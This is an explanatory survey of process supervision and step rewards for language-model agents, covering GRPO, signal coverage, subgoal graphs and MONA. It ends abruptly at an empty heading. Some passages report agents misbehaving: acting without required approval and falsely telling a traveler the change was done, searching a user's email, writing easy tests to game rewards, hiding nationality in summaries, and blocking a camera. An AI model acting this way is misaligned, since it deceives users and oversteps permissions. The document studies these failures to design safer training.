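# Process supervision for language-model agents: rewarding steps against a graph of subgoals

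## Agents, steps, rewards and subgoal graphs

Process supervision trains language models by scoring the intermediate steps of their work, either alone or together with the final result. Much of the early research was on mathematics, where a step is a line of a written solution. More recent work applies it to agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns and read the result of each action. For an agent, a step might be a web search, a click or a few lines of code. One form of process supervision for agents represents the task as a graph of subgoals, some of which depend on others, and rewards each step for the valid progress it makes on the graph. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed one such method, DARS.

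### Agents and their trajectories

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a body lotion online, in a given size and scent and below a given price. The agent starts with the request and the shop's search page. It types a query, the shop returns a list of products, it opens one, the product page appears, and so on until it buys something. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop, in which the model proposes an action, the environment executes it and returns feedback, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or reaches its limit on turns or text. A step, which many papers call a turn, is one action and the environment's response. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, or rollout.

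Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, write a trajectory as a list of steps. Each step $t$ consists of the state $s_t$ that the agent observes, the action $a_t$ that it takes, and the reward $r_t$ that the environment returns. In many agent tasks, $r_t$ is zero until the last step. The action is text, often some reasoning followed by a command, and can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). According to Feng and colleagues, a whole trajectory in a simulated household task can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

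### How reinforcement learning changes the model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and samples from them, so an agent that tries the same task twice will usually act somewhat differently each time. Reinforcement learning uses that variation. A scoring procedure rates the model's attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make actions that scored well more probable.

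Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, reduces the update to the product of two factors, the direction to move the weights to make a particular action more likely and a number for how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude produces a larger change. That number is usually the advantage, which measures how much better an action or attempt did than its comparison group.

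Training methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Some train a second model to predict how well an attempt will go from each point. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second model. It runs several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_n)}$$

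Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. Agents are slower and more expensive to run, so groups of eight are fairly common, as in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026).

If an agent makes eight attempts at the lotion task and only one ends in a correct purchase, that attempt gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0.

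- The mean is 1/8, or 0.125.
- The success lies 0.875 above the mean and each failure 0.125 below it. The average squared distance is (0.875² + 7 × 0.125²) / 8 = 0.109, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.331.
- The success gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331 = +2.65.
- Each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38.

Pu and colleagues give the general rule for one success among $n$ attempts: $\sqrt{n-1}$ for the success and $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for each failure. (Software that divides by seven when it averages the squared distances will produce +2.47 and −0.35 instead. Nothing else changes.) The same arithmetic for other results in a group of eight gives:

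| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

The rarer result always gets the number further from zero, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. Feng and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation gives disproportionate weight to tasks that the agent almost always solves or almost always fails. They also tried skipping the division, which in the lotion case would leave +0.875 and −0.125.

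### The credit assignment problem

The advantage is calculated for a whole attempt, but the update acts on individual tokens. Basic GRPO gives every token in an attempt that attempt's advantage. With agents, the one exception is text that the environment produced. For example, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) leaves retrieved search results out of the calculation because the model did not write them.

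In the lotion group, every step of the successful attempt gets +2.65 and every step of every failure gets −0.38. Suppose that in one failed attempt the agent typed a sensible query, opened a suitable lotion and selected the right size, but then clicked the wrong scent and bought the bottle. The query and the wrong click both get −0.38. The credit assignment problem is working out which actions were responsible for a result when the only feedback comes at the end. Zhang gives the example of a single wrong tool call at turn 3, which gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

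Mistakes can likewise go unnoticed when an episode succeeds. Chen and colleagues recorded an agent that had to put two bars of soap in a garbage can. It first carried a soap *bottle* to the can, then went back, found the two bars and delivered those as well. The task still counts as a success, though the agent took 14 actions and another agent took nine. If an episode like this appeared in training, plain GRPO would reinforce the trip with the bottle along with everything else.

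Some of the error cancels across a group. If all eight attempts open with the same query, its total credit is 2.65 − 7 × 0.38, which is zero apart from rounding. That seems right for a step that made no difference. If the agent opened the right product in the successful attempt and in two of the failures, the total for that click is 2.65 − 2 × 0.38 = +1.89. Both sums assume that each attempt carries equal weight in the update. Over enough attempts, training comes to favor steps that appear more often in successes than in failures. But this process is slow and noisy over long trajectories, and if a good step appears only in failed attempts, training discourages it every time.

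Zhang describes the problem for agents as having two levels, identifying which turn mattered and identifying which tokens within that turn mattered. The methods that use subgoals mostly address the first level. In DARS, for instance, all tokens in an action share the same advantage.

### Outcome rewards and process supervision

An outcome reward scores only the final result of a trajectory. It can be all-or-nothing or give partial credit. Pu and colleagues describe two versions for tasks in which a set of tests checks the agent's work. One gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes, and the other gives the fraction of tests that pass. Both are outcome rewards because they depend only on the final state.

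Process supervision scores individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compares it with outcome supervision in mathematics. The outcome supervision came from automatic checks of the final answer. For process supervision, people marked each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, which yielded about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained a model on those labels to predict whether each step of a new solution is correct. A model trained to score individual steps is called a process reward model.

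Process supervision is the general practice, and a process reward model is one possible source of the scores. Another is a verifier, a program that checks whether a condition holds. The distinction matters because, as *VeriGate* (2026) stresses, a process reward model is a learned approximation and can be biased or badly calibrated. It is also open to reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score in ways that do not serve the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a verifier exists but give little information about which step caused the result. Process rewards give denser feedback but are harder to collect and, when badly specified, easier to hack.

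### Subgoals, prerequisites and branches

Scoring a step requires some idea of what the step was for. A subgoal is a checkable condition that a successful attempt must meet. The lotion task, which Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, has four subgoals: the right type of product, the right size, the right scent, and a price within the limit.

Some subgoals depend on others. Size and scent matter only if the product type is right, since selecting the requested size and scent of a body wash doesn't satisfy a request for lotion. Chen and colleagues treat price as separate, because an item can be below the limit whatever its type. In their illustration, the agent picks a body wash at step 5 and goes back to a lotion at step 7. Between those steps, its work on size and scent loses much of its value, while its work on price keeps all of it. The size and scent selections regain their value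 when the agent returns to the lotion, provided that they still hold.

A subgoal graph represents such relations in a form that a program can use. Each subgoal is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first subgoal is a prerequisite of the second. The graph has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. With a cycle, an agent could get stuck. For example, if holding a potato required having heated it, and heating it required holding it, the agent could never begin.

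The household task of putting a hot potato on a countertop has a deeper graph than the lotion task. Under the scheme in DARS, its subgoals form a chain: locate the potato, pick it up, heat it, and place it. Picking up the potato is the prerequisite of heating it. An ancestor of a subgoal is any subgoal from which a path of arrows leads to it, so locating, picking up and heating are all ancestors of placing. If the task is to put two pillows on a sofa, the graph has two chains with no arrows between them, and dropping one pillow does not affect progress with the other.

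Two subgoals lie on independent branches when neither is an ancestor of the other. Price and product type are independent in this sense. Size and scent are also independent, even though they share a prerequisite, because getting the scent wrong doesn't make a correct size wrong.

Meeting a prerequisite does not meet the subgoal that depends on it. After finding a lotion, for example, the agent must still choose a size. If no arrow connects two subgoals, the agent can meet them in either order, so it may choose the size before or after the scent.

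### Four test beds

Most of the experiments on step rewards for agents use a small set of simulated environments, and four of them recur.

Tasks like the lotion purchase come from *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a mock shopping site built from 1.18 million real Amazon products, with 12,087 written requests collected for it. The agent can type a search or click a button, and the attempt ends when it buys. Experiments often use a smaller version; *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) uses a catalogue of 1,000 products and ends an attempt after 30 actions. The agent receives a reward only when it buys. The reward is the share of requested conditions (attributes, options and price limit) that the product meets, multiplied by a score for product type. If scent counts as an attribute and size as an option, a lotion with the right size and price but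 the wrong scent earns 2/3. A body wash that meets all three conditions earns only its type score. Because the type score also multiplies the credit for price, WebShop does not treat price separately, whereas the DARS graph does. Papers report both the average reward, as a "task score" out of 100, and the success rate, which is the share of attempts that earn the full reward, and one can rise without the other.

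ALFWorld is a set of household tasks that the agent carries out in text. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) derived it from a visual simulator with 120 rooms. In most of its six task types, the agent must find an object, do something to it, such as heat or wash it, and put it in a stated place. Typical commands are to go to a countertop or take a mug from it.

Search-R1 is a training method, but later papers also use the name for its setting, in which an agent answers factual questions using a search engine. Jin and colleagues used seven existing question sets, four of which need several facts in sequence, such as who a person worked with and then when that colleague was born. The agent alternates between reasoning and searching until it gives an answer, and the reward depends only on whether that answer matches the reference.

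In AppWorld, an agent operates everyday apps by writing code. *ProST* (2025) describes the environment as offering 750 tasks across nine simulated apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, which contain the data of about 100 fictitious people. The agent writes Python, runs it, reads the output and continues, often for dozens of turns. Hidden tests then check the final state of the apps.

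## Deciding whether the steps need scoring

Scoring steps adds work for a person, a program or another model, and a poorly chosen score can teach the agent to collect points without doing the task. Before drawing a subgoal graph, it therefore helps to know what is wrong with rewarding only the final result. The agent may succeed too rarely to learn, or it may learn to reach the right results by methods its users would object to. These problems call for different evidence and partly different remedies.

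### Groups in which every attempt fails

Suppose all eight attempts at the lotion task end with the wrong bottle. One attempt may have been a click away from the right purchase, while another bought shampoo after a single search. Because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal, training doesn't distinguish between these attempts, and the computing time spent on all eight is wasted.

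Longer tasks make such groups more common. If each step goes right 90% of the time and one wrong step ruins the attempt, a 28-step task succeeds about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸) and a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Real agents recover from many of their mistakes, so their success rates usually fall more slowly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that across research on long tasks, a single pass-or-fail signal grows less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by building denser signals for individual steps.

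In *FALCA*, Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer difficult research questions by searching the web. One copy searches and proposes candidate answers, and other copies look for evidence against each candidate. In about 66% of the training groups, every attempt received the same final reward, so a GRPO-style update could use only about a third of them.

Their remedy adds two finer scores to the reward for a correct answer. They split each trajectory into segments, and the segments leading up to a necessary intermediate fact share a reward for finding it. A language model also rates every turn as harmful, neutral, useful or critical. Each token's advantage is a weighted sum of the answer, segment and turn scores, computed without comparing attempts. A useful search therefore earns credit even if every attempt fails. This scheme averaged 64.7 over five search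 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for GRPO-style advantages.

The contrast is clearer in the ablations, in which Dou and colleagues removed one component at a time. The model reached 60.5 after learning to imitate successful trajectories, before any reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning on the final answer, without the process scores, gave 60.1, which is no improvement. Nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to have come with the process scores.

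This result still calls for some caution, because the new scheme both changed the rewards and dropped the comparison between attempts, and either change could account for some of the 3.5 points. The agent trained with it also searched for longer, averaging 79.8 turns instead of 62.8 and using about 30% more tokens. The paper also doesn't give the number of attempts per group, which matters a good deal.

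### Running more attempts instead

Pu and colleagues blame silent groups mainly on too few attempts. Their training recipe, CANOPY, keeps an all-or-nothing outcome reward and enlarges the groups. They base their argument on "signal coverage," the probability that a group contains at least one success and one failure.

Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and let $n$ be the number of attempts in the group. If the attempts are independent, all of them succeed with probability $p^n$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Both cannot happen at once, and every other group is mixed. Subtracting from 1 gives

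$$P_{\text{sig}}(p, n) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Take a task that the agent solves one time in twenty, so $p = 0.05$. With eight attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.95⁸ = 0.66, the chance that all succeed is negligible, and coverage is 34%. With 32 attempts the chance that all fail drops to 0.95³² = 0.19, and coverage rises to 81%. The reward is the same in both cases, but the task goes from mostly silent to mostly informative. The formula gives these values for other success rates:

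| Success rate of one attempt | Coverage, 8 attempts | Coverage, 32 attempts | Attempts needed for 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 4% | 15% | about 320 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% | about 160 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% | 32 |
| 0.2 | 83% | over 99% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 81% | 32 |

For low success rates the last column comes from a shortcut. The $p^n$ term is then too small to matter, so a target coverage $\tau$ requires about

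$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.005$ and $\tau = 0.8$, that is ln 0.2 / ln 0.995, or about 321.

The last row of the table is the opposite case from the third. A task that the agent solves 95% of the time gives as little training signal as one that it solves 5% of the time, because most of its groups contain only successes. This is harmless for the success rate, since the agent has little left to learn there.

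The approach starts to need a lot of compute in the case described in the top row. Pu and colleagues trained on 90 AppWorld tasks for 90 updates, making 32 attempts at each task before every update. This took 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours. Making 320 attempts at each task would take ten times as much compute.

However, $p$ changes during training. In their run, groups with no successes disappeared within about ten updates. Skills the agent learns on easier tasks presumably carry over to harder ones, so a calculation based on the starting model will often be too pessimistic. Even with 15% coverage, if training returns to the task 90 times, about 13 of those groups would be mixed and provide some signal. But the signal would be erratic. In a group of 32 with one success, that attempt gets an advantage of √31, or about 5.6, whether it found a good method or was lucky.

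On AppWorld, with up to 100 turns per task, training raised the share of standard test tasks that Qwen3-14B solved from 32.4% to 83.2%, averaged over four runs. On a harder set that included unfamiliar apps, the share rose from 19.7% to 66.1%. A single run of the trained model scored 86.9% on the standard set and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026. Several lower-ranked trained agents had used denser or step-level credit, but most of them started from other models, so the ranking doesn't show which kind of reward is better.

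The ablations come closer to the question. Pu and colleagues retrained the model with one setting changed each time and tested it with a limit of 50 turns:

| Change to the recipe | Tasks solved (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first, so long attempts count for less | 74.1 | −5.4 |
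| Hardest training tasks left out | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| No penalty for moving away from the starting model | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Two updates from each batch of attempts | 62.1 | −17.4 |

Leaving out the hardest tasks made the agent worse, although earlier teams that used small groups of attempts had found those tasks harmful. This fits the coverage argument well, because with enough attempts the hard tasks kept producing mixed groups after the easy ones had stopped.

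The 16.4 points are harder to interpret. The run with groups of eight made only a quarter as many attempts in total, so it had less experience to learn from as well as less coverage. The formula suggests that the smaller number of attempts could account for a lot of the gap. For a task solved in 5% of attempts, four groups of eight are as likely to include a success as one group of 32, because (0.95⁸)⁴ equals 0.95³². Pu and colleagues say the most important check still to run is a comparison with equal numbers of attempts.

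The 1.8-point gap for partial credit needs similar caution, because each variant had only one training run and the researchers treat the gap as suggestive. More importantly, the share of tests passed is still an outcome reward. The ablation shows that partial credit at the end did not help once the groups were large, but it does not show what credit for individual steps would have done. Dou and colleagues tested step scores without reporting the group size, and Pu and colleagues tested large groups without step scores, so neither study shows whether step scores help when groups are large.

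### Choosing tasks that give a signal

Another way to avoid silent groups is to leave out the tasks that produce them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) does this with ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment for office and customer-service work. The agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a database, for example to issue a refund or move a booking. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the correct end state. The agent gets a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if anything is missing, wrong or extra. It gets no reward for individual steps before the end.

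The researchers first ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task to estimate its success rate. They discarded tasks whose rate was most likely below 8% or above 90%, which left 187 for their largest run. By the coverage formula, 49% of groups of eight are mixed at a success rate of 8%, and 57% are mixed at 90%, so every task they kept should have produced a signal in at least roughly half its groups. They also replaced any group whose attempts all got the same reward.

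Fifty updates of GRPO raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 51.70% to 60.78% on 507 held-out tasks. Consistency improved more. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. But the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026). A drop of seven could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the agent learned to do tasks that had been entirely beyond it.

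That is roughly what one would expect from training only on tasks that the model could already solve now and then. CANOPY instead kept the hardest tasks and gave each one 32 attempts. Its trained model solved 86.9% of tasks in a single run, whereas the starting model solved 58.9% with four tries per task. The models and environments differ too much for a strict comparison, but an outcome reward seems to be enough to make an agent reliable at tasks it sometimes solves. Whether it can also teach the agent to solve tasks it never solved before depends on whether training can include enough attempts to produce the first successes.

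### What the theory promises

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares recorded trajectories that include the true reward for every step with trajectories that include only the total. It shows that an algorithm can recover usable step rewards from the totals. The algorithm looks for a reward function whose values, added up over each trajectory, match the recorded totals as closely as possible. For instance, if attempts that include a click on the right scent tend to have higher totals, the fitted function will assign value to that click. This theoretical result is sometimes taken to show that process supervision is unnecessary.

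Their main theorem limits how wrong the fitted rewards can be when someone uses them to evaluate a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing actions. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of recorded trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that pair. Step rewards would also require good coverage of this kind, so outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$.

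Those factors may be large in practice. To keep this bound fixed as $H$ grows, $N$ must grow with the cube of $H$, so trajectories ten times as long need a thousand times as many examples. This is an upper limit, and real algorithms may need far fewer. But step rewards could still save a lot of time, because the proof shows that the two kinds of supervision are equivalent only up to such factors.

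$C$ is the bigger obstacle for a struggling agent. If no recorded attempt contains the actions that lead to the right lotion, $C$ is infinite for any policy that takes them, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Jia and colleagues also point out that when a language model's state is the whole text so far, covering the final state means covering the entire trajectory. The amount of data needed can then grow exponentially with the trajectory's length. Many agents work from a full transcript, so they are close to this case.

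A second theorem in the same paper concerns step scores derived from outcomes. An action's advantage is the change it makes in the agent's chance of eventually succeeding. If that chance is 20% before the agent opens a product page and 50% afterwards, opening the page has an advantage of 0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each action with its advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever policy produced the estimates. Rewarding each step with the chance of success itself can lead the agent to a worse policy. Using the theorem requires estimating those chances by running the agent onward from intermediate states, which again requires some runs to succeed.

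Sullivan and Koller (2025) found in *GRPO Is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that outcome-only training already includes rough step scoring. When several attempts in a group begin with the same text, the update to the shared part depends on their average result. In the lotion group, the click that opened the right product occurred in the one success and in two failures, and its total credit was +1.89, or +0.63 per attempt. If the three attempts were identical up to that click, this average works as a score for all the steps they share, even though no one labeled those steps.

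Sullivan and Koller also found that standard GRPO gives more weight to steps that more attempts share, and that models trained with a correction for this reached higher accuracy sooner. They question whether expensive process reward models are worth adding to GRPO. But agents' attempts soon diverge, and after that the hidden score for each step is just the result of its own attempt. If every attempt in a group fails, the average result is zero at every step.

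### A pilot before the decision

Taken together, this work suggests measuring the success rate before building anything.

1. **Run a pilot.** Let the untrained agent try a sample of the tasks with the same tools and turn limit as in training. Then read some of the failures. A crashed server looks just like a failed attempt to the reward function, and Pu and colleagues saw similar runs stall near 47% on AppWorld until they fixed their environment, after which comparable recipes reached 73–74%. Step scores would not have repaired that.

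2. **Estimate $p$ separately for each level of difficulty.** An average can mislead: if half the tasks have a success rate of 10% and the other half cannot be solved at all, the mean is 5%, but larger groups will only ever help the first half. Small pilots also say little about rare successes. An agent with $p = 0.05$ fails 20 times in a row 36% of the time, and one with $p = 0.005$ does so 90% of the time. Pooling similar tasks gives a steadier estimate.

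3. **Compute coverage for the largest group that the budget allows.** If the result is too low, use the shortcut above to see how many attempts an acceptable level would take. No study has established a cutoff. The selection in ThinkingBox amounts to about one mixed group in two, and CANOPY aimed higher for its hardest tasks.

4. **Decide.** If coverage is adequate, train on the final result alone, and keep that agent as the baseline for any later method. If coverage is low because the agent nearly always succeeds, spend the attempts on other tasks. If it is low because the agent nearly always fails, try larger groups, easier tasks or example solutions first, and turn to step scores if the necessary number of attempts is out of reach.

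The same formula can show whether subgoals would help in that last case. Suppose the agent completes the lotion purchase in only 0.5% of its attempts but finds the right type of product in 40%. In groups of eight attempts, coverage is 4% for the purchase and 98% for the product type. A reward for the subgoal would give the agent something to learn from in almost every group. If the agent never finds a lotion, every attempt gets the same score on that subgoal too, and the graph needs an earlier or easier one.

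### Right results from wrong methods

An agent can buy the right lotion and still do something its user would object to, such as searching the user's email for a discount code. The purchase is correct, so the outcome reward is 1, and training makes the email search more likely. Running more attempts doesn't fix this, because if the search works, larger groups of attempts reinforce it more reliably.

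Sometimes a stricter final check is enough. Kundu and Milletari describe a ThinkingBox task in which a traveler wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded the difference and told the traveler that everything was done. After training on final database states, it left the booking and payments untouched in all 20. The training didn't need to score steps because the unauthorized change showed up in the database, so attempts that made it received no reward.

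That works only for misconduct that leaves a trace in the data the program checks. Li and colleagues explain that in 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the check doesn't cover the agent's final message. An agent could make the right change, give the customer a false account of it and still get full reward. An agent could also read a file it shouldn't without changing the database.

*Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the nonprofit research organization Ought, makes the general case for supervising a system's steps. They distinguish systems that people build from understandable steps and supervise step by step from systems trained end to end to optimize a measured result. In the near term, they argue, supervising steps is useful for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research. Outcomes in these areas arrive late or are hard to measure, so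 there may be no result to train on, but a person can still judge whether a step of the reasoning is sound. Their long-term argument is that a powerful system under pressure to maximize an outcome measure may find unsafe ways to score well that its designers never wanted and can't detect from the final score. They also worried about lock-in, because once people rely on a system that works end to end, it is hard to go back to one whose steps they can inspect.

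Ought's later paper *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) defines the terms more precisely. "Process" means the explicit reasoning a model performs to reach an answer, and "supervision" means checking the outputs or behavior of individual steps. In that work, the developer checked the steps and always had the correct answer to compare with. The argument for process supervision matters most where no such answer exists, so the experiments covered an easier case. The paper also acknowledges that a written chain of reasoning may not be what produced the answer. An agent's actions are better evidence, since a click or a database change happened regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

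### What the mathematics experiments found

Mathematics offered a convenient test, because wrong reasoning can still produce a right answer. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems. Training on outcomes alone did about as well on final answers and needed fewer labels, but getting correct steps required either process feedback or a learned reward model that imitated it. The best system cut the share of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with a right answer, it cut the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%, and checking only final answers would have missed much of that improvement.

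Lightman and colleagues used harder competition problems and found an advantage in final answers as well. They had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used a reward model to pick one. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports the relative gain over outcome supervision, which is about 8%. One explanation is that a reward model trained on final answers learns from mislabeled examples, because a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as good.

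In this experiment, Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions by reinforcement learning, although the experiment is often cited as evidence that process supervision trains better models. DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models for large-scale training and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that steps were hard to define, labels were hard to get right at scale, and the model learned to exploit the scores. They trained R1's reasoning mainly with rule-based rewards for final answers, and the approach spread widely.

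Outcome training may also improve reasoning indirectly. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that rewarding answers that a program can check promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses. Sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so it receives more reward over many attempts. This is usually true in mathematics, but for an agent it depends on how reliably the shortcut works. If searching the inbox turns up a discount code every time, the objectionable method succeeds at least as often as the acceptable one, and the outcome reward does not penalize it.

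### Keeping later rewards from reaching back

Scoring the steps does not solve this on its own. If later rewards still reinforce earlier actions, the agent can learn to accept a slightly worse score now for a larger reward at the end. In *MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-Myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-Step Reward Hacking*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that prevents this.

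In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for the action at step $t$ includes the rewards that follow it, $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. Under MONA, the credit is only $r_t + m_t$, where $m_t$ is an overseer's judgment, made at step $t$, of how promising the action looks for the rest of the task. For example, opening the inbox at step 3 would ordinarily get credit for the cheaper purchase at step 12, but under MONA it gets only the overseer's judgment of opening the inbox.

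The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code, and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while the code got worse. With MONA, passing the tests did not add to the reward for writing them, and the model kept writing useful ones.

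In a second experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. The rewards reflected biased past decisions, so knowing the nationality helped the model earn more reward. The model learned to encode the nationality in its summaries under ordinary training but not under MONA, where the reward for the decision could not reinforce how it wrote the summary.

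In the third, an agent in a simple grid world was meant to push one box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, but each additional box would have earned more reward. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera's view and then push in several boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

The overseer did not have to detect the scheme in any of these cases, because the step that set it up earned no extra reward. However, this protection only covers plans that take several steps, and an action that fools the overseer immediately can still earn a high reward. The settings were also small and built to contain a known exploit, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it would matter in a long office task.

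### When the best step looks wrong

An overseer can reward only the steps it recognizes as good, and the best step may not look good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, but it helped win the game. A program trained to make moves that experts approved of might never have played it. Scoring steps could likewise discourage an agent from using an odd but effective search query, or from solving a programming problem in an order no engineer would choose.

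Approving a step is easier than inventing it. An overseer can look at several options the agent has tried, ask for reasons or run a test, and end up rewarding a step that a person would not have thought of. Training on approval can therefore go beyond what the overseer could do alone. Some steps make sense only in hindsight, though, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may perform worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on those. Letting the overseer revise each judgment after seeing the outcome would recover some of that performance, but the final result would then influence the reward again.

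How much to give up to keep an agent's steps understandable depends on how much harm a bad method could do. In Go, a strange move harms no one and the result is easy to check, so there is little reason to limit the program to moves that people understand. There is more reason to limit an agent with access to someone's email and money, because a bad step could harm that person.

Subgoal graphs fall somewhere between these cases. A subgoal such as "the right size is selected" describes a state, and the agent gets credit for reaching it even by an unusual method, which greatly weakens the objection. But a graph made only of such conditions does little for oversight, though it addresses the shortage of learning signal. To rule out a method, the designer has to add a rule against it to the graph. In the hotel task, the designer could make the manager's approval a prerequisite of the room change,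 so that an unauthorized change earns no credit when the agent makes it.

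## Where step scores can come from

People labeled the steps in the early mathematics experiments, but human labeling works poorly for agents. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but an agent that opens the wrong product page can go back with one click, so how much the mistake matters depends on what the agent does next. Labeling is also expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for step scores that need neither human labels nor a list of subgoals.

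### Predicting later success

One approach trains a second model to estimate how likely the agent is to succeed from each point. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, call this probability the "promise" of a step, and the change in it from one step to the next "progress." If $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected final reward after action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, then $Q$ is the promise and the progress is

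$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

In the earlier example, where opening a product page raises the chance of success from 20% to 50%, the click has a promise of 0.5 and a progress of 0.3. The formula assumes that the environment responds predictably and gives no reward before the end.

AgentPRM outputs only the promise. Progress enters through the training loss, which penalizes errors in the predicted promise of each step and in the difference in promise between consecutive steps. Xi and colleagues motivate the second term with an agent that has to leave a page and log in, which looks like a detour, before it can post a comment there. An exact estimate of promise would already account for this, so the second term can help only because the estimates are imperfect. Removing that term made the results worse.

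The scoring model still needs labels. The usual method restarts the agent after each step, here 16 times, and labels the step 1 if any of those runs succeeds. A step that leads to success once in 16 runs therefore gets the same label as one that always does. Xi and colleagues instead collected 16 complete attempts per task, without restarts. Their label for each step blends the attempt's result with the scoring model's predictions for the later steps. On WebShop, the restart method used 1.9 times as many tokens and produced a less useful scoring model.

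Most of Xi and colleagues' experiments used the scores to guide an agent that was already trained. At each step the agent proposed several actions, and a search program kept the ones with the highest scores. In the widest search, Qwen2.5-3B solved 76.0% of 100 WebShop tasks with AgentPRM, compared with 54.5% with a more conventional model of step values. They also used the scores for reinforcement learning on two other tasks, where the agent improved more steadily than with the alternatives.

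A learned score has errors that an agent or a search program can exploit. When a smaller agent relied on a model that predicted final outcomes, widening the search reduced its success rate from 19.5% to 8.0%, probably because the wider search found more actions that the model overrated. AgentPRM's results improved under the same test. Training is a harder test because the agent keeps changing, and its attempts become less like those the scoring model learned from. The method also needs some successes at the start, since a model trained only on failures learns to predict failure everywhere.

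### Solvers that know the best next move

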